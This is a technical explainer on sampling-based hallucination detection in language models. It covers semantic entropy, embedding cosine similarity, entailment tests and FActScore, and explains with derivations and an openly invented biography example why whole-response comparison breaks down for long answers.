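# Why whole-response similarity fails for long generated text, and how claims are aligned instead

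## Comparing several answers to the same question

Large language models sometimes make false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. One family of methods looks for hallucinations by giving the model the same prompt several times and measuring how far the answers agree. These methods need neither an encyclopedia nor access to the model's internal workings. The answer being checked is the *audited response*, and the others, used only as evidence about it, are *sampled responses*.

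The answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, using the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it draws in proportion to the computed probabilities. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the method to encyclopedia-style passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. They generated the response to be checked at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more at temperature 1.

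Asking a model how sure it is takes far less computation than comparing several answers, but its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that got the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica wrong and then put its confidence at 100%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and reports that the models tested on it consistently overstated their confidence.

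### Why agreement carries information

According to Manakul and colleagues, a model's answers tend to agree on facts it learned well in training. A model trained on many mentions of Lionel Messi gives most of the probability to "footballer" after the words "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. Repeated samples therefore tend to give the same word for Messi but different words for Smith.

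In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers could not tell it was a guess, but the disagreement among the three makes this clear.

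The method works well for birthdays because each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so guesses seldom match. Wrong answers match more often when only a few are plausible. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but the model returned 2 or 3 each time, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number.

Wei and colleagues tested the relation more broadly by asking models the same question 100 times at temperature 1. They grouped identical answers, took the most frequent one for each question, and compared its frequency with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For OpenAI's o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer given in 70% of attempts would be right about 70% of the time. Each question has one short, checkable answer, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy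 on such questions carries over to long responses full of facts.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement between responses measures consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception from its training text, every sampled response may repeat it, and comparing the responses will not reveal the error.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, limit their claims to what they call confabulations, which are statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as G12D. The method does not cover learned misconceptions or systematic failures of reasoning.

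Comparing answers can't reveal an error that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. The exact count depends on settings such as the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. At a higher temperature, some of these errors would presumably have varied.

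Comparing answers from different models can reveal some errors that sampling a single model misses. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* likewise reports that when a single model's samples agree, different models disagree more on incorrect answers than on correct ones.

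Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Position*, arguing that most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty merely sort its outputs into clusters, and that tight clusters are no evidence of truth. They want researchers to check claims against external facts instead. Their objection is sound against treating agreement as proof, but much weaker against treating disagreement as a sign of error. If three answers give three different birthdays for one person, we can tell without an outside source that at least two are wrong.

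### Comparing two short answers

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) separates two decisions behind any agreement score: how to compare a pair of answers and how to combine the pairwise results into one number. A *whole-response comparison* gives each pair of complete answers a single score or verdict. There are two common ways to make one.

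An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. To compare two lists u and v, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means they have little in common. The comparison is quick because the embedding model processes each text only once. However, the lists tend to reflect a text's topic more than a particular fact in it.

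An *entailment model* reads two texts together and assigns one of three labels, a task known as natural language inference (NLI). The label is *entailment* if the truth of the first text guarantees the truth of the second, *contradiction* if they cannot both be true, and *neutral* otherwise. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "She was born in Bergen in 1921" entails "She was born in 1921", but not the reverse. By this test, two texts mean the same thing when each entails the other. The comparison should also include the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

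*Semantic entropy* builds on two-way entailment. Farquhar and colleagues sample about ten answers and sort them into groups. Each new answer joins an existing group if it and that group's first member entail each other; otherwise it starts a group of its own. In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, p₁ is the share of answers in group 1, p₂ the share in group 2, and so on. The semantic entropy is then

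SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose three samples read "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays form three groups with a share of one third each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be 1.10 in both cases, so it would not distinguish rephrasing from guessing.

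Researchers usually judge such a score by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers about one sentence long. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for an entropy computed from token probabilities without regard to meaning.

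Whole-response comparison works on short answers, but that figure depends on the model used to compare them. Hoche and colleagues obtained only 0.61 for semantic entropy with a standard entailment model, averaged over 18 combinations of other models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images. When they replaced the entailment model with one trained to recognise whether two answers give the same fact, the average rose to 0.73.

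Comparing answers also detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Tan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for semantic entropy when the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the score often rates the error as more reliable than those correct answers.

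### Measuring accuracy in long answers

AUROC needs a verdict of correct or incorrect for each item. A biography of several paragraphs rarely earns either, since most of it may be true and a few details false. For such texts researchers often use *FActScore*, a grading procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced. It splits a response into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every claim against a reference such as Wikipedia. The score of a response y is the share of its claims A that the reference C supports:

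f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A response with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 75%. When human annotators scored biographies of 183 people this way, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimates a model's average to within two percentage points.

The procedure assumes that whether a claim is supported is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally and that the reference does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Equal weighting means that a false birthplace lowers the score no more than a false hobby. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

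FActScore estimates accuracy against a trusted reference, whereas sampling estimates consistency without one. Researchers therefore use FActScore to evaluate sampling methods. They compute an uncertainty score and a FActScore for each of many responses and report the *correlation* between them, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings match. A useful uncertainty score has a strongly negative correlation with FActScore, because factual accuracy should fall as uncertainty rises. In *Luq*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call an absolute value between 0.7 and 0.9 strong and one between 0.3 and 0.5 weak.

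Zhang and colleagues also show that the usual tests involve much shorter answers than ordinary use does. Answers average 1.95 words in TriviaQA, a trivia collection on which many uncertainty methods were developed, and 3.37 words in Natural Questions, which is drawn from Google searches. In the researchers' own experiments, six models wrote biographies that averaged between 206 and 307 words, depending on the model, and contained about 36 to 52 separate facts. Samples of a two-word answer can agree or differ on only one point, while samples of a biography may agree on most of its facts, conflict on a few and omit others.

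### A running example

Each of the four responses below answers a request for a short biography of Mara Lindqvist. Lindqvist, the prize and the responses themselves are invented. The responses are much shorter than real biographies but contain the same complications.

- R0, the audited response: Mara Lindqvist was born in 1921 in Bergen. She trained as a chemist and won the Norell Prize in 1958.
- R1: Mara Lindqvist won the Norell Prize in 1961. She had trained as a chemist. She was born in Bergen, in 1921.
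- R2: Mara Lindqvist was born in 1921 in Bergen. She trained as a chemist and taught in Oslo.
- R3: Mara Lindqvist trained as a chemist and won the Norell Prize in 1958. She was born in 1921.

The table compares each of R0's four claims with the three sampled responses, assuming that Lindqvist won the prize only once. The last column gives the *support fraction*, the share of sampled responses that entail the claim. An *omission* is a sampled response that neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

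| Claim in R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 | Support fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | supports | supports | supports | 3/3 |
| Born in Bergen | supports | supports | omission | 2/3 |
| Trained as a chemist | supports | supports | supports | 3/3 |
| Won the Norell Prize in 1958 | contradicts (1961) | omission | supports | 1/3 |

Even a reader who knows nothing about Lindqvist can tell from the responses that the year of the prize is doubtful. One sample repeats it, one gives a different year and one does not mention the prize. The birth year and the profession appear in all four responses. Bergen is missing from R3, but no response gives a different birthplace. The birth year could still be wrong if the model had learned a wrong one and repeated it each time.

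The reader reached this judgement by ignoring the reversed order of R1, matching each claim with its counterpart, and treating omissions differently from contradictions. A single score for each pair of responses can't represent any of these steps. Embeddings tend to rate all four texts as nearly identical, while a strict test of equivalence counts them as four different answers. Neither result identifies the year of the prize as the point of disagreement.

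## Why embeddings rate long answers as nearly identical

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, with the same length whether it represents a three-word reply or a full page. Most embedding models are transformers, networks that compute a vector for each token and mix information between these vectors through attention. *Pooling* then turns the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. The simplest form, mean pooling, averages them. Some models instead use the vector of a special first token or of the last token, into which attention has mixed information from the rest of the text. BERTScore skips pooling and matches the token vectors of two texts individually, but it still returns one number for each pair of texts.

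Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, describe the common forms of pooling as approximately a weighted average of a text's sentence vectors. Every sentence in the Lindqvist responses is about the life of a chemist born in the 1920s, so this shared content dominates the average. Changing the year of the prize from 1958 to 1961 affects only a small part of one sentence and therefore changes the embedding very little.

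### The effect of one changed claim

A simplified case shows how little the similarity between two responses drops when some claims change. Suppose a response makes k claims, each represented by a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors have cosine similarity r, mostly because the claims share a topic. A second response makes the same claims but alters m of them, and the vector for each altered claim has cosine similarity s with the vector for the original.

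Cosine ignores the length of vectors, so the sums of the claim vectors, A and B, give the same result as their averages. The squared length of A contains k products of a claim with itself, each equal to 1, and k(k − 1) products of two different claims, each equal to r:

‖A‖² = k + k(k − 1)r

Assume that an altered claim also has cosine r with every other claim, altered or not. B then has the same length as A. The product A · B differs from ‖A‖² only in the m places where a claim meets its own altered version, which contribute s instead of 1:

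A · B = k + k(k − 1)r − m(1 − s)

Dividing this by ‖A‖² gives the cosine:

cos(A, B) = 1 − m(1 − s) / (k + k(k − 1)r)

The table shows the result for r = 0.5 and s = 0.9.

| Claims per response | One claim altered | All claims altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| 50 | 0.99992 | 0.996 |

The longer biographies that Zhang and colleagues collected contain about 50 claims each. A response of that length with one wrong claim has a cosine similarity of 0.99992 with the correct version. Even if all 50 claims are wrong, the similarity is about 0.996.

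Averaging alone explains why changing a single claim barely lowers the cosine. If the claims had nothing in common (r = 0), changing one of 50 would still leave a cosine of 0.998, but changing all of them would lower it to 0.9. When the claims share a topic, even changing all 50 has little effect. All the claims point partly in the topic's direction, so that part of the sum grows in proportion to k. Under the assumptions above, the changes point in unrelated directions, so their combined length grows only with the square root of their number.

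Real models don't meet these assumptions exactly. They give some tokens more weight than others, and attention lets a changed name affect the vectors of nearby words. Several changes can also shift the embedding in the same direction. If one response described Lindqvist as a chemist and another described a sculptor of the same name, most claims would shift towards a different topic and the cosine would fall much further. Embeddings should therefore be better at detecting that two responses describe different people than at detecting one wrong year.

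### Rewording can outweigh a wrong fact

A drop from 1 to 0.99992 would be enough to detect an altered fact if the responses were otherwise identical, but sampled responses also differ in wording. Suppose rewording gives each of the 50 claims a cosine of 0.95 with its original version. By the same formula, the cosine between the two responses falls by about 0.002, 25 times the effect of one altered fact. Ranking pairs of responses by cosine would then mostly rank them by how similar their wording is.

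This problem appears even in single sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the opposite statement scored as more similar to the original than the lightly reworded one.

Hoche and colleagues tested short answers on a larger scale. They had a language model change only the key fact in correct answers to factual questions, for example by naming Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Across 1,000 of these contradictory pairs, a general-purpose embedding model gave an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The same model averaged only 0.36 on pairs that agreed but differed in form, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris".

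The best evidence for paragraphs comes from *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026). A language model produced two variants of each original text: a near-copy with one fact altered and a rewrite meant to preserve every fact. The originals averaged about 116 words. Across 8,327 test cases, a small embedding model's average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The altered copy scored higher in 99.6% of cases.

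The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, so wording isn't the only reason for their lower scores. The gap was 0.22 for the quarter of rewrites that had grown most and 0.12 for the quarter that had grown least, though most of those were also much longer than the originals. No one checked by hand that the rewrites preserved every fact. Still, a cosine of 0.992 for a paragraph with a false statement is close to what the simplified average predicts. The model in this test uses the last token's vector, so the problem isn't limited to models that average their token vectors.

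### Variety of content and length

Gao and colleagues prove two theorems about averages of vectors of length 1. The first concerns the distance between a text's embedding and its own sentences, where distance means 1 minus the cosine. Let C_pair be the average distance between two sentences in a text of k sentences, and C_mean the average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector. Then

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

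The more the sentences differ, the further the pooled vector lies from each of them. Gao and colleagues call this *semantic dilution*. With 50 claims and r = 0.5, C_pair is 0.5 and C_mean is about 0.29, so the response's embedding has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of its claims.

The theorem describes plain averages, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether the relation holds when a real model embeds a whole text. They assembled groups of ten sentences from scientific abstracts, which were either consecutive, non-adjacent, or drawn at random from the whole collection. The Spearman correlation between C_pair and C_mean was 0.88.

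The second theorem concerns the distance between different texts. It starts with n vectors and replaces each with the average of itself and j others drawn at random. The expected average distance between the vectors falls, and it falls further as j grows. If similarity is the dot product, the fall is

(1 − α²)(1 − S) / n, with α = (n − 1 − j) / ((j + 1)(n − 1))

Here S is the average similarity before pooling. Dividing by n makes the fall tiny in a large collection, at most about 0.001 for 1,000 vectors. The larger effect comes from dividing by the vectors' lengths to compute the cosine, a step the proof treats only briefly. An average of differing unit vectors is shorter than 1, so this division raises the similarity.

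In the simplified case, suppose two responses on the same topic each make 50 claims and have none in common. If every pair of claims has cosine 0.5, the dot product of the two averages is also 0.5. Each average has a squared length of 0.51, so the cosine between them is 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. Pooling therefore makes the two responses look almost the same, although any two of their claims have a cosine of only 0.5.

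An earlier explanation, *length-induced embedding collapse*, is that attention makes the embeddings of long texts similar whatever their content. Each attention layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of all the token vectors, which smooths out the differences between them. In this explanation, the smoothing gets stronger as a text gets longer. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) also used attention to explain why lengthening a text can change its similarity to other texts even if its meaning stays the same.

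Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences in three ways to separate the effect of length from the effect of varied content. They repeated the same sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. Repetition, which adds length but no new content, brought the embeddings only slightly closer together. For the scientific abstracts, joining ten random sentences reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times.

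In a similar result from a search test, the nearest neighbour was almost always the same as before when the texts consisted of repeated sentences, but only about 70% of the time when the sentences were different, and less often as those texts grew. Length alone therefore has some effect, but variety of content has a larger one.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that length alone is enough, but it doesn't show that pooling rather than attention is responsible, because attention layers also average over the different sentences in a text. Gao and colleagues measure variety as *semantic shift*, the summed distance between neighbouring sentences multiplied by the average distance between all pairs. This measure also depends on length, because the sum grows with the number of sentences, so the fairest comparison is between texts with the same number of sentences.

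A biography covers several topics, such as birth, education, career and prizes. But all the samples for one prompt cover much the same topics, so their average embeddings are close together even when the samples disagree on details.

### Checking for the effect of length

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how strongly length can affect the average cosine in practice. They studied whether online discussion has become more uniform since ChatGPT appeared. Researchers often answer this question by averaging the cosine over all pairs of texts, and the same calculation can measure agreement among sampled responses.

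Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa, a general language model whose token vectors they averaged. Under BGE, a model trained to compare texts, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Under mpnet, also trained for comparison, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Length can therefore affect similarity even when a model is trained to compare texts.

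Longer excerpts in this experiment also contain more statements, although Liu and Shu describe length as the only thing that varies. The result therefore fits both the attention account and the account based on variety. The experiment also used comments by different people on different subjects, rather than repeated answers to one prompt.

The effect also varies between collections. On Stack Exchange answers, similarity again rose with length with DeBERTa, but it hardly changed with BGE and, up to about 40 words, fell with mpnet. The same cosine also means different things in different models. Pairs of random Reddit comments have an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A cosine of 0.92 between two sampled responses would therefore be strong evidence of similarity with mpnet, but almost none with DeBERTa.

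#### An equal-length placebo

Liu and Shu propose a check that requires no new embeddings. They replace every comment with a random comment of about the same length from the whole collection and recalculate the average cosine similarity. This placebo preserves the lengths but removes the original subject, author and date, so any pattern that remains must come from length.

An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative commenters became more alike after late 2022, while liberal commenters changed much less. In the sample used for the check, the difference between the two groups was 0.0089, and the placebo alone produced 0.0072 (81%). There was a similar false signal on two technical Stack Exchange sites, where similarity jumped after ChatGPT's release but jumped at least as much in the placebo, because answers had become longer.

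The check also works on sampled responses. A practitioner can collect several responses to each of many prompts, replace each response with a similarly long response to a different prompt, and recalculate each prompt's average cosine similarity. If the new scores rank the prompts in much the same order as the old ones, the measure is mostly ranking them by length. A measure that passes may still miss a wrong year, because the check tests only for length.

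#### Why centring is not a safe cure

A common correction, called *centring*, subtracts the collection's average embedding from every embedding and rescales the results to length 1. It is meant to remove the direction that all texts share. In the truncation experiment, similarity still depended on text length after centring, but in a different way. Liu and Shu found that the centred DeBERTa similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150 words.

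Centring can also reverse a real effect. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people given a story idea by a language model wrote stories more alike than those of people who worked without one. Liu and Shu found the same effect with uncentred embeddings from all three models. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unassisted ones with all three.

The reversal happened because the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average. Subtracting the average left them with short vectors that contained mostly small, unsystematic differences. Rescaling those vectors to length 1 then made the differences look large.

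Subtracting the average embedding of the responses sampled for a single prompt makes this problem more extreme, because the remaining vectors always add up to zero. If these vectors have equal length, the average cosine between N of them is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.11 for ten responses, regardless of how much the responses agree overall. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within groups of similar length, without centring. They also suggest measuring each text's squared distance from its group's average without rescaling.

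#### A study that found no strong length effect

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, concluded more reassuringly that length alone was unlikely to change the cosine much for MiniLM, another model trained to compare texts. A language model wrote four concise and four verbose paraphrases of each of 490 short paragraphs. Foland then correlated each entry in the embeddings with the paraphrase's length relative to the original, and no correlation exceeded 0.45 in absolute value.

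This agrees with what Liu and Shu found for mpnet on Reddit, and random pairs of texts also have a cosine near 0 under MiniLM. A carefully chosen model may therefore avoid most of the direct effect of length. But Foland compared paragraphs with their paraphrases, their summaries and unrelated texts, not with copies in which one fact had been changed. Each time summarising halved a text's length, the cosine between the text and its summary fell by about 14%. So leaving out details lowered the score noticeably even when the summary was faithful, while the altered paragraphs in Adeola's test, which used a different model, still had a cosine of 0.992.

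### Training an encoder to compare facts

If the topic dominates an embedding, one remedy is to train the embedding model (or *encoder*) to give more weight to the fact in question. Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 factual questions, and a second language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each training example consists of two correct answers, a and p, and an incorrect answer n to the same question. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, and training reduces the loss

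max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

The loss reaches zero once the first correct answer is at least 0.2 closer to the second correct answer than to the incorrect one. Because all three answers concern the same question and often share their wording, the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to use the part that differs.

After training, the average cosine for answers that differed only in the key fact fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The average for a full sentence and the matching bare name rose from 0.36 to 0.57, so answers that agreed now scored higher on average than answers that didn't. The AUROC of an uncertainty score computed from the cosines rose from 0.68 to 0.76. When the incorrect answers in training came from other questions, the AUROC reached only 0.71, which suggests that much of the gain comes from learning to ignore the topic.

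The encoder still uses mean pooling, but tokens with longer vectors have more influence on the average. Training shifted that influence from tokens about the topic to tokens that state the key fact. Hoche and colleagues found that in 232 correct answers to trivia questions, the most influential token belonged to the key fact 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

This works because each question has one target fact, so the method can assume that all correct answers mean the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" but not for a request for a biography. One correct biography may mention Lindqvist's birthplace and another her teaching in Oslo, and neither is a paraphrase of the other. A biography with 49 true claims and one false one also does not fit clearly with either the correct or the incorrect answers. An encoder that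 put most of its weight on one claim could not represent disagreement about the rest.

Adeola trained an encoder on whole paragraphs instead, teaching it to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than copies with one altered fact. The share of test cases it ordered correctly rose from 0.4% to 29%, so the altered copy still scored higher in most of them. The training also made the encoder sensitive to missing details. For one news summary that experts had given full marks for consistency, the cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because the summary left out part of the article. Two accurate biographies of the same person also contain different details, so such an encoder would count them as different even where they don't contradict each other.

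## Why strict equivalence tests rate long answers as all different

Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each entails the other. This yes-or-no test becomes very hard to pass as answers get longer, because one answer entails another only if it supports every claim in the other. Two equivalent answers must therefore have essentially the same content.

In the running example, R0 entails R3, because R3 repeats three of R0's four claims and adds nothing. R3 doesn't entail R0, because it leaves out Bergen. Neither R0 nor R2 entails the other, because R0 leaves out the teaching in Oslo and R2 leaves out the prize. R0 and R1 aren't equivalent either, because they give different years for the prize. The other pairs fail for similar reasons. No two answers are equivalent, so they form four groups, and the entropy is ln 4 (about 1.39), the maximum for four answers.

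Yet the three samples support R0's claims in 9 of 12 comparisons and contradict them in only one. Four biographies with no fact in common would also score 1.39. The test counts an answer as different whether it leaves out Bergen or changes the year of the prize.

### How the chance of a match falls with length

Suppose two answers make k claims each, and each claim has probability q of matching its counterpart. The answers are equivalent only if all k claims match. If the matches are independent, the probabilities multiply:

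P(equivalent) = q^k

| Claims per answer | q = 0.98 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

A model that repeats 95% of its claims from one answer to the next is quite consistent, but two of its 50-claim answers would be equivalent only 8% of the time. These values of q are too high for biographies, because an omitted claim also counts as a failure to match. The samples support 75% of R0's claims, and at q = 0.75, fewer than one pair of 50-claim answers in a million would be equivalent.

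Real claims are not independent. If a sample confuses Lindqvist with someone else, many of its claims will be wrong together. For a given average q, such clustering makes a complete match more likely than q^k. The probability reaches its maximum, q, only if the claims always match or fail together.

The number of groups grows with length even when answers are only a few words long. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B to questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The average answer length per question ranged from about 1 to 14 words and had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups. Length may not be the only cause, since a model could also write more when it is unsure. In a separate experiment, *SeSE* (2025) reports six or more groups for about 30% of SQuAD questions.

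Newer models also tend to write longer answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words across five question sets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B.

### A score stuck at its maximum

When n answers form n groups, each group has a share of 1/n and the entropy is

SE = −n · (1/n) · ln(1/n) = ln n

When a strict equivalence test rates ten answers as all different, their entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, whether they agree on 90% of their claims or on none. A score that is the same for every prompt can't rank prompts by reliability. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and its correlation with FActScore is undefined because the score doesn't vary.

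In practice, a few prompts will have entropy just below the maximum. If two of the ten answers match, the entropy drops to 2.16. The formula above implies that short answers are more likely to match, so these small differences may reflect length more than reliability.

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find matches. Ten answers make 45 pairs. With 50 claims and q = 0.90, the expected number of equivalent pairs is 0.23, so all ten answers land in separate groups at least 77% of the time. It takes about 20 answers to expect one equivalent pair, and about 1,900 if q is 0.75. Adding samples also raises the maximum entropy equally for every prompt, to 3.00 for 20 answers and 4.61 for 100.

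More samples do help when answers are short. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) asked five models for one brief sentence per question and varied the sample size from 5 to 100. Entropy estimates from small samples were usually too low because the samples missed some of the rarer meanings.

One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n answers form g groups, and s of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated total number of meanings is

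g · n / (n − s)

When every answer is alone in its group, s equals n and the formula divides by zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues switch to an estimate based on the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs. This exception for short answers would be the normal case for long biographies. McCabe and colleagues also point out that wrongly separating equivalent answers can raise the estimated entropy, the opposite of the error they set out to correct.

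### Added detail counts as disagreement

Even a question with a one-word answer can produce the maximum entropy. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) asked a small model for the capital of Australia. Nearly all the samples named Canberra, but several added invented details about its region, history or statistics. The entropy was 1.0 after dividing by ln n, which sets the maximum at 1.

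Pishehvar and colleagues solved the problem by reducing each response to a short final answer before grouping. This works when the answer is a single fact, but a biography has no final answer, and readers want to check details such as places and dates.

The added details can also be correct. In *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) give three pairs of answers that they consider equivalent but an entailment model rejected.

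| Subject of the question | Difference between the answers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Function of mitochondria | One adds "in the body" | 0.974 |
| What happens to heated ice | One mentions boiling before melting, the other after | 0.893 |
| What mammals have in common | One adds "like humans and dogs" | 0.927 |

The ice pair looks like a mistake by the entailment model, since both answers describe melting followed by boiling. The other two rejections fit the definition of entailment better, because a text doesn't entail details it lacks. A better entailment model would fix only some of these cases.

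Hoche and colleagues used 1,000 questions to test how added detail affects entailment. They sampled 20 answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair was "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The entailment probability between the paired correct answers, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29.

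Added detail can't explain all of this. If the long answer always entailed the short one and the reverse never held, the average would be 0.5. The score was 0.29, so the model often missed the valid direction too. The form of the answers is a likely reason, since entailment models learn mostly from complete sentences. When Hoche and colleagues paired a correct full sentence with the bare name it contained, the average was 0.27.

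Supplying the question doesn't reliably help. When Pishehvar and colleagues put each answer into a template with its question, the entailment probabilities fell even for nearly identical answers. They attribute this to the format, which was unlike the model's training data.

### Replacing the test with a graded similarity

Grewal and colleagues propose dropping the groups and using the average cosine between the embeddings of M answers:

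U = 1 − (average cosine over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs)

They tested this on three collections of short questions, with three models and five answers per question. It matched or beat semantic entropy in AUROC in every combination. For one collection, they also reported what share of answers each method would accept at its best threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 65% to 78%, but the share of incorrect answers accepted also rose from 17% to 26%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

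Using cosine similarity instead of strict equivalence worked well on short answers, where the gain exceeded the loss. On long answers, it replaces one failure with another. A wrong year barely lowers the cosine, so the measure would no longer be stuck at its maximum but would be close to its minimum for almost every prompt.

Grouping answers by their embeddings requires a distance threshold, and a poor choice can make the groups agree less with a person's. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with a person's, using short answers to questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Where the person found more than one meaning, mutual entailment agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs. Embedding groups agreed on 82% at a cosine distance of 0.05, but only 66% at 0.15. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead chooses the number of groups based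 on how compact and well separated they are, but it still produces one score for the whole set of answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also replace the groups with graded similarities, but give more weight to each answer's closest neighbours:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers, and τ controls how strongly the most similar answers dominate. f can be computed from shared word sequences, an entailment model or embeddings. Semantic entropy computed from group sizes is a special case, in which every pair in a group has the same fixed similarity and pairs in different groups contribute nothing. On the SQuAD answers, the new score's AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's. It also did better on summaries and translations.

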